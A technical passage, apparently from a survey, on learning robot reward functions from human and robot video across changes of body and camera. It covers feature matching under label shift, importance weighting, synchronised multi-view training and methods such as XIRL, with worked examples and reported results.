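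Evidence of motion can also survive, because both methods restrict only the features of single frames, while their classifiers see two or four frames together. Suppose an expert's video goes from far to near the target and a learner's goes from near to far, each with half its frames in each position. A single frame doesn't reveal which agent produced it, but a far frame followed by a near one always comes from the expert. This preserves evidence that an agent approached the target, but not that it reached it. An expert holding still at the target and a learner holding still elsewhere show the same lack of motion, so only the features of single frames can distinguish them.

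Failed demonstrations in the expert's domain weaken the confound itself, and Stadie and colleagues recorded them. In the two-variable example, adding six failure frames to the expert's six lowers the share of frames at the target from 4/6 to 4/12, which reduces Δ from 1/2 to 1/6. Adding 18 failure frames instead would reduce Δ to zero.

This balance holds only while the learner's success rate stays the same. With 18 frames of failure, the expert's domain shows the target in 1 in 6 frames. If the learner improved from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, Δ would return to 1/2, and success would then indicate the learner's domain.

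Without added failures, the conflict shrinks as the learner catches up. If the expert is at the target in 4 of 6 frames, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives these maximums for exactly matched features:

| Learner's frames at the target | Total information about the target, in bits | Most that matched features can keep, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
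| 4 of 6 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adversarial training erases the most evidence of progress at the start, when the learner most needs a reward that distinguishes success from failure. Without a useful reward, the learner may never improve enough to reach the lower rows of the table. An encoder can also go wrong as the learner improves. When 2 of the learner's 6 frames are target frames, even a deterministic encoder can match the two domains perfectly by pairing the expert's four target frames with the learner's four other frames.

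Żołna and colleagues describe an opposing effect. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, so evidence of progress is less useful for telling the two apart. The classifier then relies more on irrelevant differences, and the reward becomes less informative. Later in training, hiding the domain therefore removes less evidence of progress, but any domain information that remains is more useful to the classifier.

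Their remedy is to end the learner's episodes early, before successful behaviour becomes common in its data, so that the classifier can keep treating success as a sign of expertise. In a method that also matches features across domains, this would preserve the difference in success between the expert's and learner's data, and that difference makes matching erase evidence of progress.

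## What would invariance conditional on progress require?

Matching features separately at each level of progress would avoid both the forced errors and the erased evidence. Reaching frames would have the same features for the person and the robot, and so would carrying frames, but the share of frames in each stage could differ between them. An expert could also succeed more often than a learner without the encoder having to remove that difference from the features. But matching by stage requires knowing the stage of the robot's frames.

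### Equal features and equal meaning

Conditional invariance, Z ⊥ D | Y, means that the features Z are independent of the domain D given progress Y. Equal meaning requires Y ⊥ D | Z, so that a feature value implies the same progress in every domain. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the first property with invariant risk minimisation, which aims at the second by seeking features for which the same predictor is best in every source domain.

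Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose there are only two stages, "moved" and "not moved", and let z be a feature value. Then in domain D

P(moved | z, D) / P(not moved | z, D) = [P(z | moved, D) / P(z | not moved, D)] × [P(moved | D) / P(not moved | D)]

The left side is the odds that a frame with features z is a "moved" frame. On the right, the first factor is how much more likely z is in moved frames than in the others, and the second is how common moved frames are relative to the others. Conditional invariance makes the first factor equal across domains. If the second factor differs, the same z gives different odds for the two bodies, unless z occurs at only one stage. Under label shift, conditional invariance and equal odds can therefore hold together only if the features determine the stage.

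In the cup example, the cup has moved in 80 percent of the person's frames and 40 percent of the robot's. Suppose the hand or gripper sometimes hides the cup, so the encoder's reading of "moved" or "not moved" is correct in only 80 percent of frames, at both stages and for both bodies. The reading is conditionally invariant, but it doesn't imply the same progress:

| | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
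| Probability that the cup has moved if the reading is "moved" | 94% | 73% |
| Probability that the cup has moved if the reading is "not moved" | 50% | 14% |

A predictor trained on the person's labels would output 0.94 for the first reading and 0.50 for the second. Its average output on the robot's frames would be 0.69, although the cup has moved in only 40 percent of them. Conditional invariance alone therefore doesn't give a calibrated reward. If engineers ended a robot episode whenever the score passed 0.9, the cup would not have moved in 27 percent of those cases.

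The average reward at each stage is still the same for the person and the robot. Frames in which the cup has been moved average 0.85 and all other frames average 0.59, so the robot gains as much on average by moving the cup as the person would.

Calibrated scores can lack conditional invariance. Suppose a high feature value means a 90 percent chance that the cup has moved, and a low value means 10 percent, in both domains. To match how common each stage is in each domain, 87.5 percent of the person's frames and 37.5 percent of the robot's must have the high value. Frames in which the cup has moved then score about 0.89 on average for the person but 0.78 for the robot. Conditional invariance is more relevant than calibration for a reward that has to treat equal progress equally, and engineers can correct the calibration afterwards if they know how common each stage is.

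### How well should the discriminator do?

Features that are conditionally invariant and determine the stage carry exactly as much information about the body as the stage does. In the cup example, with half the frames from each body, this is about 0.12 bits. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding statement for Jensen–Shannon distance. If the features match within each condition and reveal the condition, the distance between the two feature distributions equals the distance between the two condition distributions. The paper's conditions are levels of crowding in images, but the proof also applies to stages of a task.

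The best discriminator should therefore be right 70 percent of the time, the same rate it would reach if it knew only the stage. A higher rate means the features still reveal the body in some other way. A lower rate means the features have lost information about the stage or the pairing is wrong. With the partly hidden cup, for instance, the best rate is 62 percent, because the reading is "moved" in 68 percent of the person's frames and 44 percent of the robot's.

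A wrong pairing can also produce a rate of 70 percent. Suppose the encoder swaps the robot's reaching and placed frames, as in the earlier example. The robot's features appear to show 10 percent reaching, 30 percent carrying and 60 percent placed. This mix is also 0.40 away from the person's, so the best discriminator is still right 70 percent of the time. Separate discriminators for each stage would detect the swap, but training them requires knowing the stage of each robot frame.

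### Weighting the source instead

Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the term "generalized label shift" when learned features have the same distribution across domains at each stage of the task. Their strict definition of label shift requires the same of the raw images. A constant feature meets the condition but carries no information about progress, so the features also have to predict the stage. Features that predict the stage perfectly meet the condition even when the domains contain different proportions of each stage.

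Their method changes how much each source frame counts. The importance weight of a stage is its share of the target frames divided by its share of the source frames:

| Stage | Person's share | Robot's share | Weight | Person's weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 20% | 60% | 3 | 60% |
| Carrying | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Placed | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 10% |

The discriminator's loss uses these weights, so both domains effectively have the robot's mix of stages. An encoder that pairs the stages correctly can now reduce the discriminator's accuracy to chance without losing any information about the stage. The weighting also adds noise, because 20 of every 100 frames supply 60 percent of the total weight. With these weights, an average over 100 frames is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 50.

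### Estimating the weights without target labels

Engineers don't know the robot's mix of stages, but they can infer it from the predictor's mistakes. Under generalized label shift, a predictor that depends only on the features confuses any two stages at the same rate in both domains. Engineers can measure those rates on labelled source frames, then calculate which mix of stages would produce the predictor's outputs on unlabelled target frames.

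Let C be the confusion matrix on the source, whose entries are the shares of frames with each combination of predicted and true stage. Let μ list the shares of target frames with each prediction. Then μ = Cw, where w is the list of weights. With the partly hidden cup, the reading is "moved" in 44 percent of the robot's frames, which gives two equations:

0.64 · w_moved + 0.04 · w_not = 0.44

0.16 · w_moved + 0.16 · w_not = 0.56

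The solution is w_moved = 0.5 and w_not = 3. Multiplying the person's "moved" share of 80 percent by 0.5 gives the robot's correct share, 40 percent, even though one reading in five is wrong. Using this share in Bayes' rule also corrects the calibration, so a "moved" reading for the robot has a 73 percent probability of being right instead of 94 percent.

The estimate becomes unstable when the predictor is weak. At 80 percent accuracy, an error of 2 percentage points in the share of "moved" readings becomes an error of 3.3 points in the estimated share of moved frames. At 55 percent accuracy, it becomes 20 points. If the readings were random, the equations would have no unique solution. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for the weights that come closest to satisfying the equations, rather than inverting C directly. They require the weights to be non-negative and the weighted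 source shares to add up to 1. Researchers are still working on the uncertainty of such estimates. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), for example, concerns tighter confidence regions for the weights.

### What the theory guarantees

If generalized label shift holds, the joint error has an upper limit:

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · BER

Here BER, the balanced error rate, is the predictor's error rate on its worst stage in the source. The proof, like the weight estimate, uses the fact that each stage has the same error rate in both domains. Each domain's total error is an average of those rates, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If the predictor misclassifies at most 5 percent of the person's frames at every stage, the joint error is at most 10 percent. With perfect marginal matching, it would be at least 40 percent.

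A predictor with a low average error on the source can still have a high error on the robot. Suppose it is wrong on 5 percent of the person's frames, all of them reaching frames. It is then wrong on a quarter of all reaching frames, and since the robot spends 60 percent of its time reaching, the predictor's error on the robot's frames is 15 percent. The method therefore also weights the task loss so that every stage counts equally.

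A second theorem covers approximate invariance. With three stages and the cup example's proportions, the difference between the two domains' errors is at most

0.8 · BER + 4Δ

where Δ is the largest difference between the domains in how often the predictor mistakes one particular stage for another. A Δ of just 0.05 raises this limit by 20 percentage points, and measuring Δ requires target labels.

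These results assume conditional invariance, but training can only match the weighted features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching with the true weights produces conditional invariance if the feature space divides into one region per stage and every frame in both domains falls in the region for its stage. This condition already requires the encoder to pair the stages correctly.

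### Experiments with image classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to three existing methods, including the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues. The weighted adversarial method beat the original on all 100 transfers between two collections of digits with artificially varied proportions, by an average of 6.55 percentage points. With the true weights, the average gain was 8.14 points.

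In another test, they kept only 30 percent of the images from the first half of the source classes. The table shows average accuracy on the target, in percent:

| Data | No adaptation | Adversarial matching | With estimated weights | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Synthetic to real images (Visda) | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office objects (Office-31) | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
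| Home and office objects (Office-Home) | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Most of the benefit came from weighting the discriminator's loss. On the digits, using the true weights only in that loss raised accuracy from 83.2 to 94.4 percent, while weighting only the task loss raised it to 84.5 percent. This supports the explanation that unweighted matching caused much of the error.

The accuracies are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because each is the best a run reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. The tests also covered only image classification, not rewards or policies.

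### What has to hold for robot video

The first requirement is progress labels in the target domain or a reliable substitute. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) shows why, using classes instead of progress. Its training objective makes the features as independent of the domain as possible within each class, so the method has to sort the target images into classes first.

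The stages must also overlap. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) states the usual condition that every label present in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, computing the weight requires dividing by zero. If an editor cut the person's videos just before the cup reached the shelf, no weighting could supply the missing placed frames. The five-pen task has the same problem because some of the gripper's states never occur in the person's video. The opposite case is easier, because if the robot never places the cup, that stage gets zero weight and the person's placed frames drop out of the comparison.

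Progress has to be visible, and about equally visible for both bodies. Suppose a person's large hand hides the cup so often that the best possible reading of progress is right 80 percent of the time, while a robot's slim gripper allows 95 percent. Conditional invariance would then force the encoder to make the robot's readings as unreliable as the person's. If a score only had to mean the same progress for both bodies, the clearer view could produce more confident scores, but frames at equal progress would then get different average rewards.

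### Stages that are too coarse

Finally, the labels must be fine enough. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives an example where features match perfectly within each class but fail in a new domain. We can interpret it as a camera problem. Let c be the cup's position relative to the edge of the shelf, so the cup is over the shelf when c is at least 0. A camera with offset a shows the cup at x₁ = c + a and a fixed mark at x₂ = a.

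| | Camera offset a | c when over the shelf | c otherwise | x₁ when over the shelf | x₁ otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Second training domain | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All positions are uniform within their ranges, so x₁ has the same distribution within each class in both training domains. The rule "over the shelf if x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies every training frame correctly. In the new domain, it correctly classifies only a quarter of the frames in which the cup is over the shelf, and its accuracy is 62.5 percent if the two classes are equally common.

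The feature pairs the wrong states even during training. A cup 2.5 units past the edge in the first domain has the same x₁ as a cup 1.5 units past the edge in the second. The difference x₁ − x₂ would recover the true position and work in all three domains, but it violates class-conditional invariance because the positions within each class differ between the training domains. The coarse labels hide this label shift, so matching within classes causes the same kind of error as marginal matching does overall.

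Mahajan and colleagues also tested trained networks on data with two features. One had a simple relation to the label that broke down in the new domain, and the other had a more complicated relation that stayed the same. Ordinary training reached 57.6 percent accuracy in the new domain, and three methods that matched distributions within each class reached between 55.9 and 64.7 percent. A method that gave similar representations to points with the same value of the stable feature reached 77.8 percent. The comparison favours this last method because it received information that the others did not have, but the result suggests that pairing equivalent states, such as two views of one moment, is more useful than just pairing members of the same class.

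Matching within stages also allows the within-stage reversals described earlier. If the encoder reversed the carrying stage, the score would jump when the robot picked up the cup and then fall as the cup approached the shelf, so a policy might learn to stop just after the grasp. If progress is uniform and the task has k equal stages, reversing every stage produces an average error of 1/(2k), which is 0.17 for three stages and 0.05 for ten.

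Dividing a task into finer stages leaves fewer frames in each stage, and a continuous progress score has no separate stages to match. Yang, Chen and Ren (2025), in *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation*, face this problem when predicting the direction of a person's gaze. They replace the separate weights with a smooth weight function and use a kernel method to compare the features at all gaze directions together. They report that this reduced prediction errors by 12.1 to 27.2 percent across four base models.

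The weight function assumes that the target labels follow a bell curve cut off at the edges. This suits gaze, because people mostly look towards a central area. It would suit the robot's progress less well, because 60 percent of the robot's frames fall in the first stage. Engineers would need a more flexible curve and enough frames to fit it.

### Labels from the predictor in doubt

Without target labels, most of these methods use pseudo-labels, which are the predictor's own outputs treated as correct. But adaptation is needed mainly when the predictor can't reliably estimate the robot's progress, so the pseudo-labels may be unreliable too. Methods based on generalized label shift refine the features and the weights together during training, as *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) describes. An error in one can therefore sustain an error in the other.

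The weight estimate doesn't need accurate pseudo-labels, only equal confusion rates in the two domains. A wrong pairing violates that condition without leaving any sign of it. Take the encoder that swaps reaching and placed for the robot, and suppose the predictor is perfect on the person. It reports reaching for 10 percent of the robot's frames, carrying for 30 percent and placed for 60 percent. The estimated weights are then wrong for two stages:

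| Stage | True weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 3 | 0.5 |
| Carrying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Placed | 0.5 | 3 |

With the estimated weights, the person's features can match the robot's exactly. The discriminator does no better than chance, the source error is zero, and estimating the weights again gives the same weights. Yet the predictor is wrong on 70 percent of the robot's frames, and it gives full reward the whole time the robot is reaching.

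Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove in general that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimate returns those weights, whether or not they are the true ones. Unweighted matching is the case in which every weight is 1, so once it succeeds, the estimate shows no label shift. In their digit experiments, the estimated weights moved steadily towards the true ones but did not quite reach them. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the weights change during training.

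Choosing only confident pseudo-labels doesn't necessarily correct a predictor's errors about class proportions. Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019), in *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, tested ten adaptation methods on 22 tasks in which both the images and the class proportions changed, and eight of the ten often did worse than no adaptation. Their own method, which outperformed most of the others, trains on the most confident pseudo-labels, on the assumption that these reflect the target's true proportions. However, it keeps the same percentage of each predicted class, so the selection has the same proportions as the predictions. If the predictor assigns 20, 60 and 20 percent of a robot's frames to three classes whose true shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the selected frames will also be split 20, 60 and 20.

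Labeling errors do the most harm at rare stages. In their work on counting, Liang and colleagues prove that if at most a share ε of each domain's data has the wrong condition, and the loss lies between 0 and B, the total matching loss changes by at most 2Bε. They explicitly don't extend this guarantee to the distance between distributions within rare conditions. For example, suppose the cup really is placed in 10 of every 100 robot frames, and the predictor labels those correctly but also labels 5 others "placed" by mistake. Then a third of the frames used to match that stage are wrong.

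Poor early predictions make this worse. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that under severe label shift, too many unreliable pseudo-labels can misalign class centres. Yang and colleagues note that such errors can trap training in a poor solution, so they add a marginal matching term. The term may help the method get started, but under label shift it also favours the wrong label proportions.

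Breaking the circle requires information from outside the predictor. A few labelled robot frames would expose the swap above, because the predictor would label reaching frames as "placed". Engineers could also pair frames by the actions that connect them, or label several bodies and look for features that are conditionally invariant across them. Wu and colleagues favour using several labelled source domains, partly because there is no known way to find conditionally invariant features reliably with the algorithms of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. Wu and colleagues prove that their own approach finds such features under particular models of how the data arise. It would work for a new gripper only if what stays constant across the labelled bodies also stays constant for that gripper. It may also discard useful features that vary among the source domains.

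A predictor built this way can help check others. If its error on the robot's frames is at most 5 percent and a second predictor disagrees with it on 40 percent of them, the second must be wrong on at least 35 percent. Wu and colleagues use this kind of check to derive a lower bound on target error without target labels, provided the invariant features are correct.

### When there is more than one route

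Conditioning on progress assumes that one number can describe it. Some tasks with several routes allow this. Suppose the task is to hang up a red cup and a blue cup, and the person always starts with the red one while the robot starts with the blue. After one cup, both are half done. Conditionally invariant features can record how many cups are hanging, which is enough for the reward, but they can't record which cup it is.

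Other tasks have no ordering that suits both bodies. Suppose a cup is either lying on its side near the shelf or standing upright further away. These are the numbers of steps that each body might need to finish:

| State of the cup | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| On its side, near the shelf | 5 | 20 |
| Upright, further away | 10 | 12 |

The person is closer to finishing in the first state, and the robot is closer in the second. No single score for the state of the cup can rank the two states correctly for both. If the score follows the person's ranking, it rewards the robot for knocking the cup over near the shelf, even though this makes the robot's task longer. If the score is based on each body's remaining steps, the same state has two different values, so progress depends on the body as well as the world.

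Engineers could restrict the shared score to milestones that every successful route passes through, such as the cup leaving the table and the cup standing on the shelf. Between milestones, they could give each route its own measure of progress and match features only among frames on the same route. This would require labels for the route as well as the stage, and frames on a route that only one body can take would have no counterparts from other bodies.

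## Is a change of camera easier to handle than a change of body?

A change of camera is easier to handle if both cameras can record at the same time. Suppose two cameras film a person putting a cup on a shelf. Frames taken at the same moment record the same state of the world, so they have the same progress, however slowly or clumsily the person works. The two videos therefore have identical progress distributions, and each frame has a known match in the other video. When the body changes, the person and the robot perform the task in separate runs, at different speeds and perhaps through different states, so timestamps can't match their frames.

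Known pairs rule out mistakes that distribution matching allows, such as the reversed encoder that outputs progress p in one domain and 1 − p in the other. If p is uniform from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between paired features is 1/3 for that encoder and zero for the correct one. The distance is also zero for a constant encoder, so training on pairs needs a second term that keeps the features of different moments apart.

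This advantage comes from filming the views simultaneously. If a robot is filmed from the left on Monday and from the right on Tuesday, the two sets of videos show different runs, whose progress distributions may differ. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which trains policies to act the same way from every view, requires synchronised cameras or a simulator that can redraw one state from several angles. Most single-camera robot data sets have neither, and the paper warns against making approximate pairs from separate runs.

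### Two phones and a pouring robot

An early system built a reward from synchronised video. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring liquids with two smartphones, one showing the pourer's own view and the other moving freely around the scene. Training used three frames at a time: an anchor a, a positive p from the other phone at the same moment, and a negative n from another moment in the same sequence. The encoder f had to satisfy

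‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where α is a margin. Neighbouring moments look almost alike, so the encoder has to use details such as the tilt of the container to separate them. A constant encoder fails because both distances are zero.

The alignment test used the encoder to find each frame's closest match in another video, then measured how far that match was from the correct position. The error was 18.8 percent with synchronised views, 25.8 percent when the same footage was used one view at a time, and 28.1 percent with random choice.

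They then trained a robot arm to pour beads, using a single video of a person as the demonstration. The reward at each time step was higher when the features of the robot's frame were closer to those of the person's frame at the same step. After ten rounds of ten attempts, the robot poured consistently. It did not learn the task with rewards from the other encoders they tested, including the single-view version.

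This policy test changed the body as well as the camera, but the training loss never compared a person's frame with a robot's, because each group of three frames came from one sequence. Reversing the order of the robot's features would have left the loss unchanged. Sermanet and colleagues called the correspondence between bodies somewhat surprising and suggested that things with similar functions and appearances align naturally. They also found it important to include footage of robot arms, about 20 minutes of it. The reward compared frames by time, so it also favoured keeping the person's pace.

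### Pairing states by replaying actions

Simultaneous filming can't cover every change of appearance, since a robot can't work on two different tabletops at once. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) instead pairs images by replaying actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. In the paper's version, the environments share states, actions and goals but look different, and each image can come from only one state.

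An encoder Φ has perfect alignment if, for any two environments e and e′ and any two states s and s′,

Φ(xᵉ(s)) = Φ(xᵉ′(s′)) if and only if s = s′

where xᵉ(s) is the image of state s in environment e. The "if" half gives one state the same features everywhere, and the "only if" half keeps different states apart. This is stricter than invariance conditional on progress, because even two states at equal progress must have different features.

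Ordinary exploration doesn't provide suitable data for this. The policy chooses actions from images, so a new background can change what the robot does and which states it visits. Matching features across these recordings then pairs the wrong states. Han and colleagues avoid the problem with aligned sampling:

1. Run the policy in one training environment and record its actions.
2. Replay those actions from the start in every other training environment, whatever the images show.
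3. Treat frames that follow the same actions as views of the same state.

This works if the dynamics are nearly deterministic, so that the same actions lead to nearly the same state.

The matching loss is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, computed between small batches from different environments. Using aligned batches makes it sensitive to pairing. For example, let the feature be a single number, uniform from 0 to 1, and let the loss be the squared difference between the batch averages. With 32 frames per batch, as in the experiments, the expected losses are:

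| Batches | Correct encoder | Reversed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| From separate runs | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Aligned | 0 | 0.010 |

Training on aligned batches favors the correct pairing, whereas training on separate runs does not. Han and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, the loss can't reach zero while paired features differ. A second loss pushes apart the features of random frames from the same environment, which prevents collapse. Their encoder also learns to reconstruct images.

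The reward is the negative distance between the features of the current image and those of a goal image, so errors in the features directly affect the reward. Han and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a simulated arm. They trained in three environments and tested in others with new backgrounds, tabletops or textures. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over seven runs, measured as an angle for the door task, so lower is better:

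| Method | Reach | Open door | Push | Pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit, the underlying algorithm | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Skew-Fit with altered training images | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| MISA | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| DBC | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Aligned sampling | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Skew-Fit trained on a single environment | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

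MISA and DBC are designed to ignore details that don't affect future rewards. They did worse even though their reward was the true distance to the goal. The last row gives reference performance without a change of appearance. Aligned sampling closed between half and two thirds of the gap between ordinary Skew-Fit and this reference. Han and colleagues report that about 15 percent of the data had to be aligned, although their settings list a sixth for three tasks and a third for the door.

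One ablation directly tests the danger of marginal matching. When Han and colleagues kept the matching loss but applied it to ordinary recordings, the door-opening agent learned poorly even in the training environments, because its features mixed different states. In new environments, it did worse than a version with neither the matching loss nor the loss that pushes frames apart. Removing only the loss that pushes frames apart did less harm, and on the pick-up task it slightly improved the results.

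These scores measure policy performance, and each goal image came from the same environment as the robot's frames. The experiments therefore don't test whether a goal image from one environment gives the right reward in another. They also changed the scene's appearance without moving the camera.

### Why replay fails for a new body

Replay works only if two bodies respond to the same actions in the same way. Suppose one arm has two 30-centimetre links, and another has one 30-centimetre link and one 20-centimetre link. The same joint commands straighten both arms towards a cup 60 centimetres away. The first reaches the cup, but the second stops 10 centimetres short. Aligned sampling would pair these frames, and the matching loss would then give "at the cup" and "still reaching" the same features. Replay can't be used between a person and a gripper, because they don't share a set of actions.

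Randomness can be a problem even when the body stays the same. In the pick-up task, the features of a single state differed more between environments, and Han and colleagues suggest this may be because the task is more random. Filming with both cameras at once avoids this problem because they record the same events, such as the cup slipping.

### When each camera shows only part of the task

Han and colleagues assume that every image determines the state. Klein, Weinberger and colleagues drop this assumption in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023). Their learner chooses one perspective for each demonstration, and each perspective may show only part of what matters. The learner tries to match the expert's behaviour as seen from every perspective.

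Their first theorem covers linear rewards and linear perspectives. Let φ be a list of true features of the state, such as the cup's coordinates. The reward is a weighted sum w · φ, with weights of total length at most 1, and each perspective shows a linear transformation of φ. Let μ_E and μ_L be the expected discounted totals of φ for the expert and the learner. If there are n perspectives and the learner matches the expert to within ε/n in each, then

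|w · (μ_E − μ_L)| < ε/σ + ρ · diam

The left side is the difference in total reward. On the right:

- **σ** is the smallest factor by which the combined perspectives scale any direction they don't erase.
- **ρ** is the largest reward weight along any direction they do erase.
- **diam** is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies.

If the perspectives together erase nothing, ρ is zero, and exact matching guarantees the expert's total reward.

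For example, suppose each of two cameras measures the cup's position along one horizontal direction. If the directions are at right angles, σ is 1. If they are 10 degrees apart, σ is about 0.12, so the same matching error can reduce the reward by about eight times as much. With a single camera, the learner could match the view perfectly and still be wrong about the cup's position along the direction the camera doesn't measure.

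For nonlinear rewards, matching every perspective perfectly may not be enough, even if the perspectives together contain all the information. Klein and colleagues prove this with a two-action example, which we can restate with the cup. Suppose an overhead camera shows whether the cup is over the shelf, a side camera shows whether it is at shelf height, and the reward is 1 only if both are true.

| | Expert | Learner |
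|---|---|---|
| Half of the runs | Over the shelf, at the right height | Over the shelf, too low |
| Other half | Not over the shelf, too low | Not over the shelf, at the right height |
| Share of runs over the shelf | 50% | 50% |
| Share of runs at the right height | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0 |

Each camera records the same distribution for both agents, but the learner never succeeds. If the reward were linear, with half a point for each condition, both agents would average 0.5. Many measures of progress, however, combine conditions nonlinearly. Two synchronised cameras would solve the problem if the reward processed their frames together, because the paired frames would show which conditions occur in the same run.

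Matching can still work for some nonlinear rewards. It is enough that the reward is a sum of terms, that the features each term depends on are all visible from at least one perspective, and that the learner matches the probabilities of whole sequences, not just averages. Matching can also work when these conditions aren't met. In one simulated test, an agent learned to move a point to a target from views that each showed one axis or nothing, although the true reward, the negative distance to the target, was nonlinear.

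### How much current rewards depend on the camera

Many recent video rewards change when only the camera moves. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered only the viewpoint in videos of successful runs. In simulation, turning the camera by 8 degrees changed the rewards of three existing models by 41 to 55 percent. On real videos, the rewards changed by 16 to 35 percent. The rewards from their own model, which tries to separate task-relevant changes from other visual variation, changed by 28 percent in simulation and 4 percent on real videos. These figures don't show how much a policy would suffer, because a uniform change in reward might leave the frames ranked in the same order.

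Other recent work reports the same sensitivity. When *MARVL* (2026) switched cameras every five steps during a successful run, the reward from a general vision-language model fluctuated sharply, while the reward from a fine-tuned encoder stayed consistent. *RMTL* (2026) found that a general vision-language model gave substantially different scores to six views of the same moment, and used the average score as the reward.

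Averaging is a weak way to combine views, though. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, adapted the Robometer progress predictor to individual tasks and compared two ways of using a second camera. One averaged separate predictions for the two views, and the other processed both views together, along with the position and direction of each camera. The table shows the mean absolute error in predicted progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the first camera was far to the side:

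| Simulated task | One view | Two views, averaged | Two views, processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

In a single view, a cube resting on another can look like a cube behind it, and averaging in a second estimate doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Most of the improvement came from processing the views together, which reduced the error on the pick-up task to 0.037 even without camera geometry. Geometry mattered more with one camera, where it lowered the error by 14 to 27 percent.

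These figures come from single training runs, and Tu, Tan and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with the reward. For policies, a change of camera can still be a serious problem. In *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), policies that learned by copying demonstrations from a fixed view succeeded in 3.1 percent of tests on four real-robot tasks. Adding training on the positions of the gripper and objects relative to the camera raised the success rate to 68.1 percent.

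### What the camera does not see

Pairing can't supply evidence that is missing from an image. Suppose a gripper has just grasped or just missed the cup. One camera shows the contact, but the other shows only the back of the gripper, and its image is identical in both cases. Any reward computed from that image alone must also be identical. If true progress is 0.5 after a grasp and 0.3 after a miss, the best single guess is 0.4, which is off by 0.1 in either case.

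Training on pairs can make the better camera's features less informative. The second camera's features are the same for a grasp and a miss, so pulling the first camera's features towards them removes the evidence of contact. Later frames may show the grasp when the cup rises with the gripper, but the robot then gets its reward late. Knowing the second camera's exact position doesn't help either, because the gripper still blocks its view of the contact.

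A second camera that sees the contact can solve the problem if its images are also available when the reward is computed. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) notes that a robot's own arms may block the view of its workspace, and reports significantly better progress prediction with several views than with one. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a reward model judged whether real robots had completed, partly completed or failed three tasks. The model was right 83.9 percent of the time with one view and 92.8 percent with several.

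An extra camera helps only if it shows something relevant to the task. *MVR* (2026) added a wrist camera to a reward that already used outside views. Success improved on some tasks that depend on close contact, such as unplugging a peg, but fell slightly on some that mainly require broad arm movements. Average success over ten tasks was 0.51 with the wrist camera and 0.54 without it, a difference well within the reported variation.

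## Can timing, motion or human judgment supply the correspondence between bodies?

Two cameras can record the same attempt at a task, but a person and a robot must make separate attempts, so no recording supplies matching frames of the two. Researchers have tried to infer these matches from weaker evidence: the order of events in each video, ratings of whole attempts, and the paths that hands and grippers follow.

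### A round trip between two videos

The method of Zakka and colleagues, called XIRL, relies on timing. It assumes that all videos of a task share some states that correspond in time, even if the bodies work at different speeds. The encoder learns from a loss called temporal cycle-consistency, which follows a frame from one video to another and back. For a robot video and a human video, the steps are:

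1. Pick frame number t of the robot video.
2. Compare its features with those of every human frame. A human frame at feature distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d²). The weighted average of the human features is the robot frame's "soft" nearest neighbour.
3. Compare that average with every frame of the robot video, weighting them the same way.
4. Average the robot frame numbers using the new weights. The result, μ, is where the round trip ends.
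5. The loss is (μ − t)².

If a trip starts at frame 40 and its final weights are split equally between frames 40 and 44, it ends at frame 42 and the loss is 4. Training averages this loss over many frames and pairs of videos, and needs no labels for progress or for the body. A constant encoder would have a high average loss, about 833 for a 100-frame video, because every trip would end in the middle.

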